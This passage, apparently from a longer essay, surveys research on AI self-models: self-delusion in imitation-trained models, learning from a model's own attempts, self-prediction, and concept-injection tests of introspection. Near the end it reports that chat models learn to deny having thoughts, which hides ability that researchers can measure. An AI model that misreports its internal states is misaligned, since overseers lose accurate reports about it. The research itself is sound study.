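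The mechanism can be very simple. A male cricket sings by moving his wings, which blows air over the hairs that warn him of approaching predators. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, recorded from crickets whose nervous systems produced the song's rhythm while their wings stayed still. Neurons in the escape pathway still responded less to a puff of wind that coincided with the rhythm. Since the wings made no wind, the motor signal must have inhibited these neurons.

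If this counts as a self-model, an engineer could build one into a robot that has no goals of its own. The need for a self-model is therefore separate from the need for goals. A learner that never acts causes none of its input, so it has no effects of its own to subtract. It may still have to cope with someone else's movements, but the network that learned nouns from a child's head camera did so without any record of how the child's head moved.

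### When a predictor mistakes its own choice for evidence

A model that has only predicted other people's behaviour has the problem when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not show what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

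Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box A at random. If it treats this pick as an expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in A}\mid \text{pick A})=\frac{1\times0.5}{1\times0.5+0\times0.5}=1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that an expert would pick A if the prize were in A or in B. The model is now certain of winning, and would have been equally certain if it had picked B. If it treats the pick as its own action, the pick is no evidence about the prize:

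$$P(\text{prize in A}\mid \text{do}(\text{pick A}))=0.5$$

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. They compare the correct calculation to the efference copy because both prevent a system from mistaking its own actions for evidence about the world.

Opening the box would soon end this delusion, but others can last. Ortega and colleagues also describe five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so an expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one. A model that mistakes its own choice for an expert's therefore multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is best by six. If the machine then pays nothing, the model divides those odds by three, which still leaves them twice as high as before the choice. In three simulated runs of 20 rounds,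 a model that made this mistake settled on the best machine once, while a model that treated its choices as its own actions did so in all three.

Something similar may happen when a language model writes. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell did write the paper.

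Ortega and colleagues point out that this difficulty remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and results, because the data still lack the hidden knowledge that guided the experts. This limits how well a system can learn to act by imitation. The model was accurate about the boxes, prizes and experts, but it lacked a fact about itself, that it had picked without the information the experts had.

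### Learning from its own attempts

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the model act during training and have an expert correct it. The model assigns probabilities to the expert's next action and takes an action of its own. The expert then reveals the right action, and the training algorithm penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. Because the model's own actions are now often wrong, it learns not to treat them as evidence. The drawback is that an expert has to be available to respond to whatever the model does.

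Douglas and colleagues showed that records of the model's own attempts can be enough. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts set 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned the ten fixed settings. It also learned that the padlock opens once an expert has finished with the switches, so it greatly overestimated its own chance of success.

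The researchers then trained the model on its own games, labelling the failures as failures. Their measure of delusion, which would be zero if the model judged its chance of success exactly right, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model hardly got better at opening the padlock, succeeding in 16.3% of games before this training and 17.1% afterwards, but its knowledge of how often it failed improved. It acquired this knowledge by predicting a record, as it had learned everything else, but this record was of its own behaviour.

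Another kind of error comes from failing to account for what the model itself will do later. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any game that begins with a heart wins half the time, and all other games lose. When people play at random, two-thirds of the winning games begin with a heart, because most players who begin with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A model trained on these games and asked to produce a winning one therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would do better to begin with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in the other two rounds and always win.

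Suppose the model now trains repeatedly on its own winning games. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this leads to the best possible play if the model initially gives every move some chance of being tried. Unlike the padlock correction, this training requires someone to select the winning games, so it resembles reward training and relies on an assigned goal.

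### How far the loop between acting and sensing has closed

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. They noted that a model's output becomes part of its input, but the model does not distinguish it from what others have written. They compared this to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

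They expected developers to close the loop because doing so would make models more useful, and they described three ways it might happen. A model's text could end up in its successor's training data. Developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users. Or a model could learn continuously from users' responses, which would be the fastest. They added that a later version could identify with an earlier one only if the two were similar enough.

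Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop between models' actions and what they perceive would increase the models' self-awareness. They imagined a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would also work very well.

Agents now receive the results of their actions while they work on a task. Reward training uses such results to change a model's weights, though usually only before the model is released. Douglas and colleagues suggest this training may improve assistants partly by reducing the errors described above.

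Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. Current agents are weak evidence for this because developers have deliberately trained them to pursue tasks.

### Whether a model can predict itself

In a trivial sense, a language model always predicts itself. Its probabilities for its next token are exactly right because it uses them to choose that token. A harder test is to ask the model what its answer to a question would be like, without letting it write the answer first.

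Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers to a given prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second letter would be. Before being trained on examples of their own behaviour, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. After training on 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

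A model might predict itself this well just by learning from the examples of its behaviour, as another model could. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of Meta's Llama 70B, using the same number and mix of examples as Llama had received. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself also changed, without new examples of self-prediction. But the models failed when they had to predict something about a long output, such as a story.

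Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access, or information about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), a model's advantage in predicting itself could also come from differences in data or design between it and the outside model. It may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found that models' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

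A more recent experiment also found no advantage in a model learning about itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, each with about 8 billion weights, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Each model learned to predict its own answers in one version and the other model's answers in another. Both kinds of training helped considerably, but the models that learned about themselves did no better than those that learned about each other. Larger models might behave differently.

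A self-model does not require privileged access, though such access matters for whether models introspect. People can learn from someone else that they snore, and the padlock model learned its failure rate from a record that any other model could have read. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, may be another kind of self-knowledge that comes largely from prediction. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on suitably formatted questions.

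Models are much worse at describing their general character. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that their self-descriptions are generic. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. In one test of ten models, they rarely did better than chance.

### Whether a model notices a change inside it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a model's self-knowledge by changing its internal state. He recorded Claude's activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern of numbers that roughly represented bread. He then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

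Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word for the concept, and also identified the concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

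Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the cricket's problem. He inserted a random word into Claude's response, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident, but it more often said it had meant to use the word if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. Claude seems to check a word against an earlier internal state that resembles a plan to say it, which gives it some ability to tell its own output from words inserted by someone else.

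Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection of injections in large open models but narrowed what the result means. The models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without injecting it into the activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. They may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting its source. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

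Lindsey told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability "emerged without training". That is right in that nobody had trained Claude for this task, but purely pretrained models do not seem to have the ability. In Lindsey's tests, none reported injections more often when one was present than when none was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated which later stage of training produces the ability, using OLMo, a 32-billion-weight model whose developers had released a version from each stage.

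The decisive stage was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the better one and less likely to give the worse one. The table shows how much more often OLMo reported an injection when there was one than when there was not. The first row is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the rows between the first and last show the effect of further training on that version.

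| Training | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −11.5 |
| More fine-tuning, on the better answers | −13.5 |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Preference training straight after pretraining | +8.4 |

Imitating good answers was not enough, so these results count against the idea that prediction alone produces every kind of self-knowledge. Someone had to supply a standard for which answers were better, which is close to assigning a goal. But the model did not have to act and observe the effects, because this kind of preference training uses a fixed set of answers. The training pairs did not have to be about a particular subject either, since each type of data the researchers tried produced at least some of the ability.

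The ability may also be stronger than the tests show, because chat models learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a Google model's internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

### Which comes first

The necessity claim depends on self-models coming before knowledge of the world. In many animals they probably do. Much of the worm's model of its own movements seems to be in place before it learns anything, and any animal that acts from birth must already have some way to discount the effects of its own actions. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open whether a machine would have to follow the same order.

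The padlock model learned in the opposite order. It learned the ten fixed settings from experts' games while it was still badly wrong about itself, and a second round of training then corrected most of that error. An identical model that learned only from random moves opened the padlock in about 0.05% of games. Douglas and colleagues argue that it is more efficient to learn a task's structure from records first and correct the model's error about itself afterwards, because learning the structure takes most of the data. Similarly, pretrained language models contain a great deal of information about places, games and people before the later training that lets some of them notice a change in their own activations.

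A learner that acts on what it knows needs to know which actions were its own, and it can't learn this from other people's records. Text written before a model existed cannot describe that model's particular abilities and mistakes. Someone has to run the model and record what it does, or the model has to use information from its own internal states. Learning from data is therefore enough for a learner to know its own place in the world only if the data include information about the learner. The learner does not need a goal for those data to be collected, since the researchers collected them in the padlock experiment.
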